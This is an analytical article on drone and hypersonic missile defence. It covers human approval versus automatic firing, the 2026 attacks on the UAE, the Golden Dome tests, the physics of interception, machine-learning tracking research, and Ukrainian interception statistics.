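Suppose 40 drones attack, and the defenders have 60 seconds to fire. Their launcher can fire an interceptor every two seconds, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target. The defenders fire at most once at each drone, and one person needs five seconds to approve each shot. The table shows the average number of drones destroyed when one condition is changed at a time.

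| Situation | Separate approval of each shot | Automatic firing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 interceptors ready, all drones tracked | 9.6 | 24 |
| Only 10 interceptors ready | 8 | 8 |
| Radar tracks only 10 of the drones | 8 | 8 |
| Launcher needs 6 seconds between shots | 8 | 8 |
| Only 10 seconds in which to fire | 1.6 | 4 |

Automatic firing makes a large difference in the first row, where approval is the slowest step. It makes no difference in the next three, where the limit is the number of interceptors, the number of tracked targets or launcher time. With only ten seconds to fire, automation more than doubles the number of drones destroyed, but 36 of the 40 still get through, and earlier detection would help much more.

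The defenders could also get most of the benefit in the first row without removing the person. If one person took ten seconds to approve firing at the whole group, the launcher would still have 50 seconds, enough to fire 25 interceptors and destroy an average of 20 drones. In the last row, a ten-second approval would use up all the time, so somebody would have to give it before the attack.

Slow reloading can leave a defender short of interceptors for the next raid too. If a launcher holds eight interceptors and takes half an hour to reload (both figures are illustrative), it has only eight in total for two raids 20 minutes apart. An attacker who knows this can send cheap drones first and more dangerous weapons a few minutes later.

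Cost has a similar effect over weeks or months. In the simulation by Starý and colleagues, a short-range missile costs between €50,000 and €150,000, and an example small drone costs €12,000. If a €100,000 missile hits 60% of the time, the defender spends about €167,000 per drone destroyed, nearly 14 times what the drone cost. Some one-way attack drones cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine. Guns are much cheaper to fire but reach only a few kilometres. Collins told Congress that the United States is developing a low-cost interceptor to "restore magazine depth" and plans to test it against a target in 2028.

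### The attacks on Israel and the Gulf

On 13 April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with more than 150 one-way attack drones, 30 cruise missiles and more than 100 ballistic missiles, by Collins's count. The drones had to fly about 1,000 km, which takes more than five and a half hours at 50 m/s, so defenders who detected the launch had plenty of time to prepare. One person approving a shot every five seconds would need 12 and a half minutes for 150 drones. The drones alone are therefore a poor example of an attack too fast for people, though approvals could still have become a problem if many drones had reached the same defenders together or arrived while the crews were busy with ballistic missiles. In October 2024 Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles, and Collins mentions no drones in that attack.

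Iran's attacks on the United Arab Emirates in 2026 were larger and lasted much longer. They began on 28 February, and by 3 March the UAE's defence ministry had counted 812 drones, 186 ballistic missiles and eight cruise missiles (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). Ibrahim (2026) reported the same day, in *UAE 'at highest level of readiness', intercepts 172 ballistic missiles*, that the ministry said 755 of the drones had been intercepted. The other 57, or 7%, were not.

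About a week later, the ministry's totals had reached 1,475 drones detected and 1,385 intercepted, with 90 falling inside the country, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad. Subtracting the earlier totals gives 663 more drones, of which 33, or 5%, got through. The defence may have done better because fewer drones were arriving each day, or because the crews had learned from the first attacks. If some drones escaped detection, the true share that got through was higher.

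Later totals are less useful. Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept six ballistic missiles, seven cruise missiles, 39 drones* (2026) gives 1,514 drones intercepted, which is exactly the earlier 1,475 detected plus the 39 new ones, so the total seems to include the 90 drones that got through. By 31 March it had reached 1,977, which Janes (2026) describes as drones "engaged". Treating that figure as the number shot down would imply that no drones got through.

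In the first four days, the UAE detected a drone about every seven minutes on average, though the drones almost certainly came in groups. If several groups overwhelmed a crew, faster approval might have stopped some of the 57 drones that got through. But daily totals can't show whether a drone got through because of slow approval, a missed shot, late detection or an empty launcher. They do show that a defence can stop well over 90% of the drones it detects and still let dozens through. By the time 90 drones had fallen in the country, the Iranian attacks, including missiles, had killed six people and injured 122.

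The drones in these attacks were easier to prepare for because they were launched from far away. A group launched from a few kilometres away would be much more like the case in the first row of the table, provided the defenders were on watch with enough weapons ready. Faster approval would probably have done little to protect the Russian air bases that Ukraine surprised in the Spider Web attack, because approval can be the slowest step only once a base is ready to fire.

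### MADIS, Merops and Octopus

The US Marine Corps' MADIS (Marine Air Defense Integrated System) combines most of the equipment needed to stop a drone. It has a radar that covers all directions, visible-light and infrared cameras, a jammer, Stinger missiles and a 30 mm cannon, according to Defense One. It can track threats much faster than a person. In March 2025 the arms company Anduril won a $200 million contract to give the system more autonomy and add a small drone that attacks incoming drones. A MADIS crew could use the faster tracking and still decide when to fire.

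Merops, an American interceptor system that Ukraine has used against Russian attack drones, launches small drones that can steer themselves to the target if jamming cuts the radio link. If a person picks the target before launch, there is still a human in the loop.

According to The Cipher Brief's article, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor goes further and is designed to detect and destroy Russian drones in flight without a person approving each interception. If so, Octopus is an autonomous weapon system and would be among the clearest examples in drone defence. But the article quotes no developer, operator or official on this and gives no record of Octopus working this way in combat. It also places Octopus among systems with "supervised" autonomy, which suggests a human on the loop rather than out of it. The claim is plausible but needs confirmation from Ukraine's defence ministry, the manufacturer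 or a unit that uses it.

The article argues that requiring approval for every interception in a saturation attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire "within fractions of a second". That could well be true for a gun firing at a drone that is almost overhead. It is less convincing for an interceptor drone, which takes much longer to reach its target. If the interceptor flies at 80 m/s towards an attacker that is 5 km away and approaching at 50 m/s, they meet after about 38 seconds, so a five-second approval adds relatively little delay. The crew could also launch the interceptor at once, check the target during the flight, and call it back if they had made a mistake, which is impossible with bullets. The recall would need a working radio link, which jamming could cut.

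### The June 2026 Golden Dome test

On 23 June 2026 Hegseth announced a successful test for the Golden Dome missile shield. He said the Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat (DDAD) system had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats" (The Debrief, *Golden Dome Advances with Deployment of New Counter-Missile Capability*, 2026). He also said the test used directed energy (the category that includes lasers and high-power microwaves) and the system defeated every threat. The word "deployment" in the headline is misleading, since this was a test.

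The targets were drones and cruise missiles, so the result is no direct evidence that the system can stop a hypersonic weapon, which Golden Dome is also supposed to do. It could be important evidence about drone defence, but The Debrief noted that the Pentagon gave no technical details. "A multitude" might mean five targets or fifty, a big difference for a system meant to stop mass attacks. It is also unclear what the system did "autonomously". Hegseth praised the "elite warfighters" who took part, and one of them may have approved the firing or been ready to stop it.

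Officials later described the purpose of the tests more modestly. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told reporters in August that there had been two tests and that Hegseth had been speaking about the second, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to Defense Daily. Guetlein did not identify the equipment, Aerospace America (2026) reported. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests "were designed to validate software" and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He also said the program had spread the tests over greater distances than ever before to stress the system.

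Gibson's account doesn't contradict Hegseth's, because a test of software and data links can also involve destroying targets. But passing a track correctly from a radar to a separate weapon is not the same as beating a large attack by an enemy who is trying to win. The Pentagon's independent testing office did not oversee the June test. Guetlein said a "separate entity" leads the validation in close coordination with that office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gibson promised larger and more complex tests over the following year, if Congress funds them.

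## How is a hypersonic weapon intercepted, and which steps must be automatic?

The targets in the Golden Dome test were drones and cruise missiles. A glide vehicle is harder to stop because it is much faster and can turn during most of its flight, so the defenders can't know in advance exactly where an interceptor will meet it. Computers have to keep recalculating the meeting point until the last fraction of a second. A person is far too slow to do this, but may still have time to decide whether to fire.

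### From launch to impact

Suppose a glide vehicle travels 2,000 km from launch to target. In the boost phase, a rocket accelerates it for about a minute and a half. The exhaust is very bright in infrared, but only an interceptor that is already nearby can reach the missile in time, which is why Emil Michael wants to put interceptors in orbit.

According to the trade magazine European Security & Defence (2025), the missile coasts near or above the edge of the atmosphere after its engine burns out, and the glider separates, dives and then pulls up to begin its glide. Wright and Tracy say the glide phase typically covers about half the total distance for gliders with ranges of up to a few thousand kilometres. In this example that is 1,000 km, which takes nearly seven minutes at an average of 2.5 km/s. The final dive, called the terminal phase, may take only half a minute.

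Most existing American interceptors can't reach a glider in the middle of its flight. Wright and Tracy explain that the SM-3 and the Ground-Based Interceptor work only above about 100 km, because at lower altitudes the air heats their infrared sensors too much. These interceptors could engage the missile only while it coasts in space, when decoys might fool them. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) works down to about 40 km, but gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly lower.

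THAAD might hit a glider that is just re-entering the upper atmosphere, where the air may be too thin for it to turn much. In the example, this happens roughly 1,000 km from the target, and European Security & Defence puts THAAD's range at around 200 km. A battery next to the target would be much too far away, so the defenders would need another one under the flight path, near the re-entry point.

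The United States hopes to close this gap with the Glide Phase Interceptor, which is still in development and about three years late, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosts Funds for Hypersonic Interceptor to $1.3 Billion* (2026). For now, defenders mostly have to wait until the end of the flight, when the glider comes within reach of Patriot or the Navy's SM-6. These interceptors steer by pushing against the air and protect fairly small areas. Wright and Tracy found that a glider has to stay well above Mach 5 throughout its glide to evade the best defences of this kind, so slower hypersonic weapons may be easier to stop.

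### Warning, tracking and fire control

A more powerful ground radar still can't detect targets beyond the horizon, which hides a glider for most of its flight. The manufacturer of THAAD's radar says the newest version acquires targets at twice the range of the previous one. If this raised the detection range for a glider from 400 to 800 km, doubling it again would add only 24 km for a glider at an altitude of 40 km, which is below the horizon at distances beyond 824 km.

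Raising the sensor extends its line of sight. According to CSIS's *Extending the Horizon*, the line of sight to a target flying at 300 feet is about 25 nautical miles (46 km) from a sensor 10 feet off the ground and 323 nautical miles (598 km) from an aircraft at 60,000 feet. By the horizon formula given earlier, that aircraft would have a line of sight of about 1,380 km to a glider at an altitude of 40 km.

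Satellites can cover a much larger area, but guiding an interceptor requires much more accurate and timely data than detecting a launch. *Getting on Track* (Dahlgren, 2023), a CSIS study of sensors for hypersonic defence, distinguishes three levels of sensing. Missile warning detects a launch and shows roughly where the missile is heading. Missile tracking follows the missile after its engine stops. Fire-control-quality tracking locates it accurately and quickly enough to work out when to launch an interceptor and where to send it.

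Older American satellites are good at detecting missile launches because rocket exhaust is so bright. A glider is also hot, but much fainter. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) quotes Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, as saying that hypersonic targets are "10 to 20 times dimmer" than what the United States normally tracks from geostationary orbit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*, Dahlgren thinks the glider's wake may help with detection, because air strips molecules from the glider's surface and the resulting chemical reactions may give off distinctive light.

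Closer satellites also receive more of the glider's light and can locate it more precisely. A satellite 1,000 km from the glider receives about 1,300 times as much light from it as a geostationary satellite, which is about 36,000 km up. If the measured direction is off by one part in 10,000 (an illustrative figure), the line to the glider is off by 100 metres at 1,000 km and by 3.6 km at 36,000 km. An infrared sensor measures the direction to an object but not the distance, so the defenders need at least two satellites looking from different angles.

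Satellites in low orbit each cover only a small part of the Earth and soon move on, so more are needed. One low-orbit constellation that Dahlgren modelled has 135 satellites, while one at 10,000 km has 15. The American plan uses satellites with a wide field of view to find the glider and direct more sensitive satellites with a narrower view towards it.

### What HBTSS has demonstrated

The Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS) is the Missile Defense Agency's prototype of the more sensitive kind. It consists of two satellites, one from L3Harris and one from Northrop Grumman. In June 2024 they observed a hypersonic test flight for the first time (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*). The agency said only that the sensors had "successfully collected data after launch" and that it would spend several weeks assessing the data.

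In the more important test, off Hawaii on 24 March 2025, an aircraft released a medium-range missile with a manoeuvring hypersonic front end, and the destroyer USS Pinckney detected it, tracked it and fired a simulated SM-6 at it. The Missile Defense Agency's *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) describes the test as an opportunity for HBTSS to collect data. It says "space capabilities" passed data through a fire-control system to the ship for the simulated engagement, but doesn't name the satellites that supplied the data.

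Other accounts credit HBTSS with more. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the test showed HBTSS data could detect, track and perform a simulated engagement of the target, although the agency's release attributes all three to the ship. A year later, L3Harris' *Proven On Orbit* (2026) said the company's prototype had "proved its ability to provide fire-control-quality tracking against hypersonic threats". L3Harris sells these satellites, and in July 2026 it announced a Space Force order for 18 more missile-defence satellites.

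The company may well be right, but its claim is hard to judge without knowing the size of the tracking error, the delay in passing on the data, or which interceptor was supposed to use it. Dahlgren, whose study had financial support from L3Harris and other defence companies, points out that "fire-control quality" is relative. A track with an error of several hundred metres might be good enough for an agile interceptor with a good onboard sensor but useless to a simpler one.

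Two satellites are also too few to prove that the United States can track a glider continuously wherever it flies. Albon reports that in 2024 the head of the Space Development Agency, which is building the larger constellation, said even a planned test was hard to observe because the satellites had to be over the right place at the right time.

### Where the glider could go

A radar that loses a ballistic warhead for 30 seconds outside the atmosphere can still find it again easily, because gravity is almost the only force on it. A glider can turn at any time. If it turns with a steady sideways acceleration, its distance from the path it would otherwise have followed is approximately:

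> Sideways distance = ½ × acceleration × time²

A glider accelerating sideways at 10 m/s², or about 1 g, moves ½ × 10 × 10² = 500 metres sideways in ten seconds. It could turn either way, so the defenders have to consider a band one kilometre wide, which grows to nine kilometres after 30 seconds. At 5 g, which is easier to reach in the denser air near the ground, the glider could move 2.5 kilometres to either side in ten seconds.

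These distances are why the track has to be continuous. A sensor trying to find the glider again after a 30-second gap might have to search the whole nine kilometres, and might confuse the glider with another object. A 1 g turn also adds an error of 5 metres if the glider's position takes one second to reach the interceptor's computer, and the error can be 500 metres if it takes ten seconds.

Software must therefore combine data from many satellites and radars quickly. Dahlgren calls this an underappreciated source of delay, because software problems have held up earlier satellite systems. Several organisations also have to cooperate to make it work. Under a 2022 agreement described in the US Government Accountability Office's *Missile Defense*, the Space Development Agency builds the low-orbit satellites, while the Missile Defense Agency builds the ground systems that use their data for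 fire control. A consortium of nine companies is working on Golden Dome's command-and-control network, according to DefenseScoop.

Even with a perfect track at launch, an interceptor has to receive corrections in flight and then steer by its own sensor, or seeker, at the end, because the target can keep turning. In the earlier worked example, the interceptor took about 33 seconds to fly 50 km. In that time, a glider turning at 1 g could move more than 5 km to either side.

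### Why the interceptor has to turn harder

Suppose the glider begins a 5 g turn three seconds before the two vehicles would have met. In those three seconds, it moves 225 metres sideways. An interceptor that responded instantly could match this with its own 5 g turn. If it responds half a second late, it has to cover the same distance in two and a half seconds, which takes about 7 g, and if it responds a full second late, it needs about 11 g.

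The interceptor always responds somewhat late to a target's turn, because its software needs a few measurements to distinguish a real turn from sensor noise. In proportional navigation, the standard textbook method, the interceptor turns in proportion to how quickly the direction to the target is changing. With a common setting, it eventually needs three times the acceleration of a steadily turning target. If it also estimates and allows for the target's acceleration, the peak it needs falls to one and a half times the target's. Both figures assume equipment that responds without delay.

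High closing speed makes late corrections much harder. A glider at 2 km/s and an interceptor at 1.5 km/s approach each other head-on at 3.5 km/s. If the seeker first detects the glider 20 km away, the interceptor has 5.7 seconds to change course, and correcting a 500-metre error takes an acceleration of about 3 g. If the seeker detects it at 10 km, the interceptor has half the time and needs about 12 g to make the same correction. Doubling the closing speed would have the same effect as halving the detection distance.

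A better track can make up for some of this. If the satellites and radars reduce the error from 500 metres to 100, the interceptor needs only about 2.5 g, even from 10 km. Dahlgren describes this trade-off between accurate sensors and expensive interceptors.

Thin air also makes it harder for an interceptor to turn. At 30 km, the air has less than 2% of its sea-level density, so the interceptor can't get much sideways force from its fins or body. DARPA's Glide Breaker programme is working on thrusters that could turn an interceptor more tightly than its target. According to European Security & Defence, Boeing is testing how the jets from such thrusters interact with the air flowing past the vehicle.

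### Which steps a person can take

The glider and interceptor in this example come 875 metres closer together in the quarter of a second that a person needs to react to a light, so nobody could steer the interceptor by hand. Automatic homing is not new in missile defence, because ballistic targets also approach too fast for manual steering. THAAD's interceptor flies at about Mach 9, or roughly 2.7 km/s, so it approaches a warhead travelling at 3 km/s even faster than the interceptor in this example approaches the glider.

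The table goes through the engagement sequence for a glider.

| Step | Task | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find the rocket's exhaust, then the fainter glider | Machine, though a person can question an alarm |
| Track | Combine measurements into one position, speed and heading | Machine |
| Identify | Separate the glider from the spent rocket, debris and decoys | Machine, though a person can judge whether this is an attack |
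| Predict | Keep updating where the glider could go | Machine |
| Decide | Choose an interceptor and give permission to fire | Machine proposes, person can approve |
| Fire | Launch within the calculated period | Machine, once it has permission |
| Guide | Send course corrections to the interceptor | Machine |
| Home | Steer by the interceptor's own seeker | Machine |
| Check | Find out whether the glider is still flying | Machine measures, person can review if there is time |

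A person could still decide whether the defence fires, while the computer keeps tracking the glider and updating the planned shot. Approval delays the launch only if it arrives after everything else is ready.

The person also needs less information than the interceptor does. In the 2,000 km example, a warning satellite could report the launch more than ten minutes before impact. An officer could use some of that time to check whether it was an announced test or a space launch, and then approve firing at that missile if it came within range. The system would launch the interceptor later, once the track was accurate enough. The officer would still be in the loop, but would decide before anyone knew exactly where the glider was going, so it would be sensible to have a way to withdraw the approval.

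Without satellite warning, the defenders lose this option. According to a CSIS report quoted in Defense Daily, hypersonic speed "leaves little time for computing a fire control solution, communicating with command authorities" and completing the other steps. That is a good reason to let the crew of the ship or battery decide, since contacting a distant commander could take longer than the decision itself, but it isn't by itself a reason to remove the crew from the decision.

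DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, a paper for an air chiefs' conference in Dubai, goes further and recommends AI-enabled command and control that works "at machine speed" with a human on the loop. Tracking and guidance clearly need machine speed. Whether the system should also fire unless somebody stops it depends on how late the glider is likely to be detected, so the answer could differ between a ship relying on its own radar and one with good satellite data.

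### What machine learning could improve

Conventional software already does the calculations described above. A standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the target's position and then combines the prediction with a new measurement to produce an estimate between the two. If the filter predicts that the glider is 1,000 metres to the left of a reference line, the radar measures 1,040, and the filter gives the measurement a weight of one quarter, the new estimate is 1,010. A low weight filters out more noise but makes the software slower to detect a real turn. Engineers can run several filters at once, each designed for a different kind of manoeuvre, and rely most on the ones that fit the measurements best.

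Researchers propose machine learning mainly to recognise turns sooner or predict them further ahead. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) combines three kinds of neural network for this purpose. The LSTM and GRU parts retain information from earlier in a sequence, so such a network can learn, for example, that a certain change of course usually comes before a longer turn.

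Defenders can use a prediction like this to decide which part of the nine-kilometre band to watch first. It can't make the band smaller, because the glider can physically reach all of it. The prediction also depends on the flights in the network's training data, and real flights by an enemy's gliders are scarce. If the enemy programs a manoeuvre that the training data didn't include, the network may give a wrong prediction with high confidence. The defenders would be safer using the network alongside a conventional calculation of everywhere the glider could go.

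*Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro, 2026) addresses the last few seconds of an interception. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a good estimate of it could show that a target is starting or reversing a turn before the target has moved far. In the three-second example, responding half a second sooner reduced the turn the interceptor needed from 11 g to 7 g. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, normally in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026), by the same researchers, applies it to flight control, which turns guidance commands into movement of the vehicle.

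Learned guidance has worked in flight against much slower targets. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) built a small interceptor aircraft for use against drones like the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone. A neural network takes processed images from a single camera and directly controls the aircraft, which intercepted targets in simulation and in flight. They also developed two conventional controllers for comparison but tested those only in simulation, so the flights don't show that the network is better than they are.

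Van Hamersveld and colleagues note in the drone study that people still fly interceptors of this type by hand, so automating them gives software a job that a pilot can do. At hypersonic closing speeds there is no pilot to replace, so a neural network in the seeker would replace other software.

Machine learning could change the person's role more at the identification step. European Security & Defence expects future defences to use AI to distinguish real targets from decoys, and some research cited in the 2025 trajectory paper tries to infer what a glider is meant to attack. Such software might identify a nearby carrier as the glider's target and the objects around the glider as decoys. A ship's captain would still give permission to fire, but would have little chance of checking either conclusion first.

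## Has hypersonic interception been shown to work?

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone intercepting a hypersonic glide vehicle, in a test or in combat. Ukraine has shot down dozens of missiles that news reports call hypersonic, but these were aeroballistic missiles, which follow a more predictable path than glide vehicles. Ukraine's success seems to have depended largely on whether a Patriot battery was nearby and had interceptors left.

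### Kinzhal and Zircon over Ukraine

In May 2023, weeks after its first Patriot batteries arrived, Ukraine said it had shot down a Kinzhal. Later that month it claimed to have shot down six in a single attack. *Russia’s Options for Theatre Missile Coercion*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, treated these claims as a sign that Russia might find it harder to threaten NATO with such missiles.

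In August 2024, Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, reported that Russia had fired 111 Kinzhals since February 2022 and that Ukraine had shot down 28 of them (25%), along with two of six Zircons (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024). Ukraine stopped only 4.5% of 1,388 ground-launched ballistic missiles, such as the Iskander and the Tochka-U. Those missiles are no faster than the Kinzhal, so speed can't explain the difference. Russia probably aimed a larger share of its Kinzhals at places with Patriot batteries, while many of the ground-launched missiles landed near the front or arrived before Ukraine had any Patriots.

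Syrskyi's totals are probably more reliable than the bulletins that Ukraine's air force issues after each attack. OSW (2024), a research institute in Warsaw, noted that his success rates were much lower and concluded that the Ukrainian command had been checking its earlier reports. Rates that analysts calculate from the bulletins may therefore be too high.

The Zircon may not be a hypersonic cruise missile, though Russia describes it as one and claims a speed of up to Mach 9. Rushton (2026), in *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles*, reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency recorded a top speed of Mach 6.8 and found that the missile burns solid fuel and flies a quasi-ballistic path. The agency has a reason to play down a Russian weapon, but it also identified 70 companies involved in making the missile or its parts, which suggests it has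 examined wreckage. If the agency is right, shooting down a Zircon adds to the evidence about fast, nearly ballistic missiles but provides none about cruise missiles with scramjets.

Combat claims have been badly wrong before. In the seminar *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026), a physicist who chaired a 2025 study of missile defence for the American Physical Society (APS), recalled that President George H. W. Bush credited Patriot with 43 successes in 45 attempts against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Lamb said there was no clear evidence that it had stopped even one. Ukraine's claims deserve more trust, partly because its air force also admits to nights when it stopped nothing.

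### Why the rates swing so widely

The table compares Syrskyi's totals with later counts. RUSI's *Iskander* (2025) used Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk's record of attacks. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* (2026) analysed air force records, and UK Defence Journal's *Ballistic missiles remain Ukraine's hardest air threat* (2026) reported the air force's result for one night in July. For the last row, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) combined the air force's count of interceptions with an outside group's estimate of launches, because the air force had not published a launch count.

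| Period | Missiles | Launched | Shot down | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 – August 2024 | Kinzhal | 111 | 28 (25%) | Ukrainska Pravda |
| September 2022 – October 2025 | Iskander and Kinzhal | 939 | 227 (24%) | RUSI |
| June – September 2025 | Iskander and the similar KN-23 | 179 | 67 (37%) | RUSI |
| 1–24 October 2025 | Iskander | 78 | 14 (18%) | RUSI |
| January 2026 | Ground-launched ballistic | 54 | 21 (39%) | Kyiv Post |
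| January 2026 | Zircon | 3 | 0 | Kyiv Post |
| Night of 5–6 July 2026 | Ballistic | 29 | 0 | UK Defence Journal |
| September – November 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic | about 331 | 26 (8%) | The New Voice of Ukraine |

Monthly figures vary even more. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, put the interception rate for ballistic missiles at 44% in August 2025. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* reported a fall from 37% in August to 6% by September. The foundation's figures then rose from 15% in October to about 30% in November and nearly 40% in January. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) thought a delivery of Patriot interceptors might explain the January figure.

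The average interception rate obscures large differences between attacks. In 273 of the 345 attacks in Ivaniuk's record, Ukraine stopped none of the Iskanders and Kinzhals, while in 18 it stopped all or most of them. Results varied similarly in the summer of 2026. Geekweek Interia's *NATO dotrzymało słowa, Ukraina strąciła wszystkie superpociski Rosji*, a Polish report from June, describes Ukraine intercepting every missile over Kyiv, including Zircons. In early July, Ukraine stopped none of 29 missiles. RUSI pointed out that a night without interceptions doesn't mean that Patriot missed, since Ukraine had only six batteries and Russia could aim at places they didn't cover.

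But the interception rate also fell in places where Ukraine was known to have a Patriot launcher, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. RUSI also considered whether Russia may be firing the Iskander on a steeper path. The missile would then come down faster, which would give defenders less time and let it turn harder at the end, because the force available for turning grows with the square of its speed. RUSI found this plausible, but noted that Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has hit much faster targets in tests. Another possibility is that Russia has improved the missile's decoys. This would fit reports that Russia had changed the missile's software, but there is no direct evidence of better decoys.

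The third explanation is that Russia overwhelms the defenders by firing many missiles at once. If humans are too slow, a crew that has to approve each shot should do worse as more missiles arrive together. RUSI found this explanation unconvincing. On some readings of the data, Ukraine does better against larger salvos, and crews can easily distinguish ballistic missiles from drones by their speed and height. The comparison between salvo sizes is imperfect because Russia probably aims its largest salvos at cities like Kyiv that have Patriots, but it doesn't support the idea that crews are falling behind.

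The shortage of interceptors explains much of the low interception rate in late 2026. Ukraine faced about 331 missiles in 83 days, or roughly 120 a month. President Zelensky said it was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month, about a quarter of the number it used to get, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. If each interceptor had hit a different missile, Ukraine would have stopped 10% of the missiles, and it stopped about 8%. The two figures are close partly by chance, because Ukraine may have had some older stock and crews often fire two interceptors at one missile. But with so few interceptors, even instant approval of every shot could hardly have raised the rate above 10%.

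The shortage extends beyond Ukraine. The United States used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest type in 2025 and hopes to reach 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. The article begins by saying that defenders have minutes and sometimes only seconds, but most of the rest is about the shortage of batteries and interceptors. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* recommended faster detection, faster interceptors, larger stockpiles and better allocation of them. Better allocation might include deciding faster which missile to shoot at, but the recommendation doesn't require removing the person.

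### Missiles that Iran calls hypersonic

Iran calls its Fattah missiles "hypersonic" and says it has fired some at Israel. The Fattah-1 is a ballistic missile with a warhead that can manoeuvre on the way down, so it is more like a Kinzhal than a glide vehicle.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many Fattahs the defenders stopped. Collins, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that Israel, the United States and their partners had "defeated" Iran's attacks of April and October 2024, June 2025 and March 2026, but did not break the results down by missile type. Lamb estimated that Israel and the United States intercepted about 60–80% of Iran's medium-range missiles. He also estimated that nine or ten of the more than 300 ballistic missiles Iran fired in its two 2024 attacks got through. Both estimates can be right only if many other missiles failed in flight,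 Israel let those heading for empty land fall, or the 60–80% rate comes from later attacks.

The United Arab Emirates' defence ministry reported a higher rate, saying that by 3 March 2026 the country had intercepted 172 of the 186 ballistic missiles it had detected, or 92%. This rate isn't directly comparable with Ukraine's, because the missiles, defences and distances differ, but the UAE did begin the war with full launchers.

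By Lamb's figures, Iran's medium-range missiles travel at about 3 km/s, faster than many gliders at the end of their flight. These interceptions show that a defence can stop a weapon arriving at well over Mach 5. They provide little evidence about whether it can stop one that can keep turning for several minutes before it arrives.

### Glide vehicles

Russia and China have not used the Avangard or the DF-17 in war, so the evidence on glide vehicles has to come from tests. In the most relevant one, a March 2025 exercise off Hawaii, the destroyer USS Pinckney used a simulated SM-6 against a target vehicle developed by Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia described the exercise as a race and wrote that "the destroyer was faster".

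The claim is overstated because the ship did not fire an interceptor. The exercise tested whether the ship could find the target, track it and calculate how to intercept it. It could not test whether a real SM-6 would receive its corrections in time, find the target with its own seeker and turn hard enough to hit it. A simulation can estimate all of this, but the estimate depends on how well the engineers have modelled the interceptor and the target, and the last few seconds are the hardest to model.

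According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Missile Defense Agency next planned a live interception of the same kind of target with an upgraded SM-6. Naval News' *Aegis Combat System Demonstrates System’s Capability to Counter Hypersonic Threats* also described the 2025 exercise as a preview of live interceptions. The agency does not appear to have announced a result by December 2026, though it could have carried out the test without saying so.

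The United States nevertheless relies on the SM-6. In 2025 Collins told Congress that the missile and its associated system on Navy ships were the only American defence against manoeuvring hypersonic targets, Defense News reported. The missile may well work against some of them, but the public evidence is a simulated shot.

Another demonstration, Project Maverick, should take place on the US east coast in 2027. Collins said it would prove that the agency could "track and engage" advanced glide vehicles by combining data from elevated sensors. He didn't say whether a live interceptor would hit a target, and after the 2025 exercise, "engage" can't be assumed to mean that.

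### The Glide Phase Interceptor

The Glide Phase Interceptor, which Navy ships would launch, is meant to fill the gap in defences during the middle of a hypersonic glider's flight. The programme's delivery date has already changed repeatedly.

In June 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the interceptor's technology carried considerable risk. The Missile Defense Agency planned to go ahead without an independent assessment of that risk or an independent cost estimate. The Pentagon accepted the criticism. Its cost office produced a first estimate that summer, and its research office completed technical assessments in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The agency changed its plans to address many of the concerns in the first assessment. In July 2026 officials said they would update both reviews again before product development, which the interceptor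 had not yet reached.

The Missile Defense Agency originally planned to deliver the Glide Phase Interceptor in 2035, but in a law for fiscal year 2024 Congress required at least 12 interceptors for testing by the end of 2029 and full capability by the end of 2032. In 2024 the agency chose Northrop Grumman as the only contractor, years earlier than it had intended and before either competitor had completed a preliminary design review. Defense News explains that major programmes ideally keep two competitors until a later review, to hold down prices and improve the designs. The early choice saved money, but in 2025 delivery slipped from 2032 back to 2035.

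Collins told Congress that the delay was "primarily a resourcing" problem, although some technology still needed several years of work. Defense Daily's *MDA Says GPI To Deliver Four Years Faster After Previous Delays* also lists the early choice of a contractor and technological issues among the causes. In April 2026 the agency awarded Northrop Grumman another $475 million, raising the total from $832.8 million to about $1.31 billion and bringing delivery forward to 2031, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track*.

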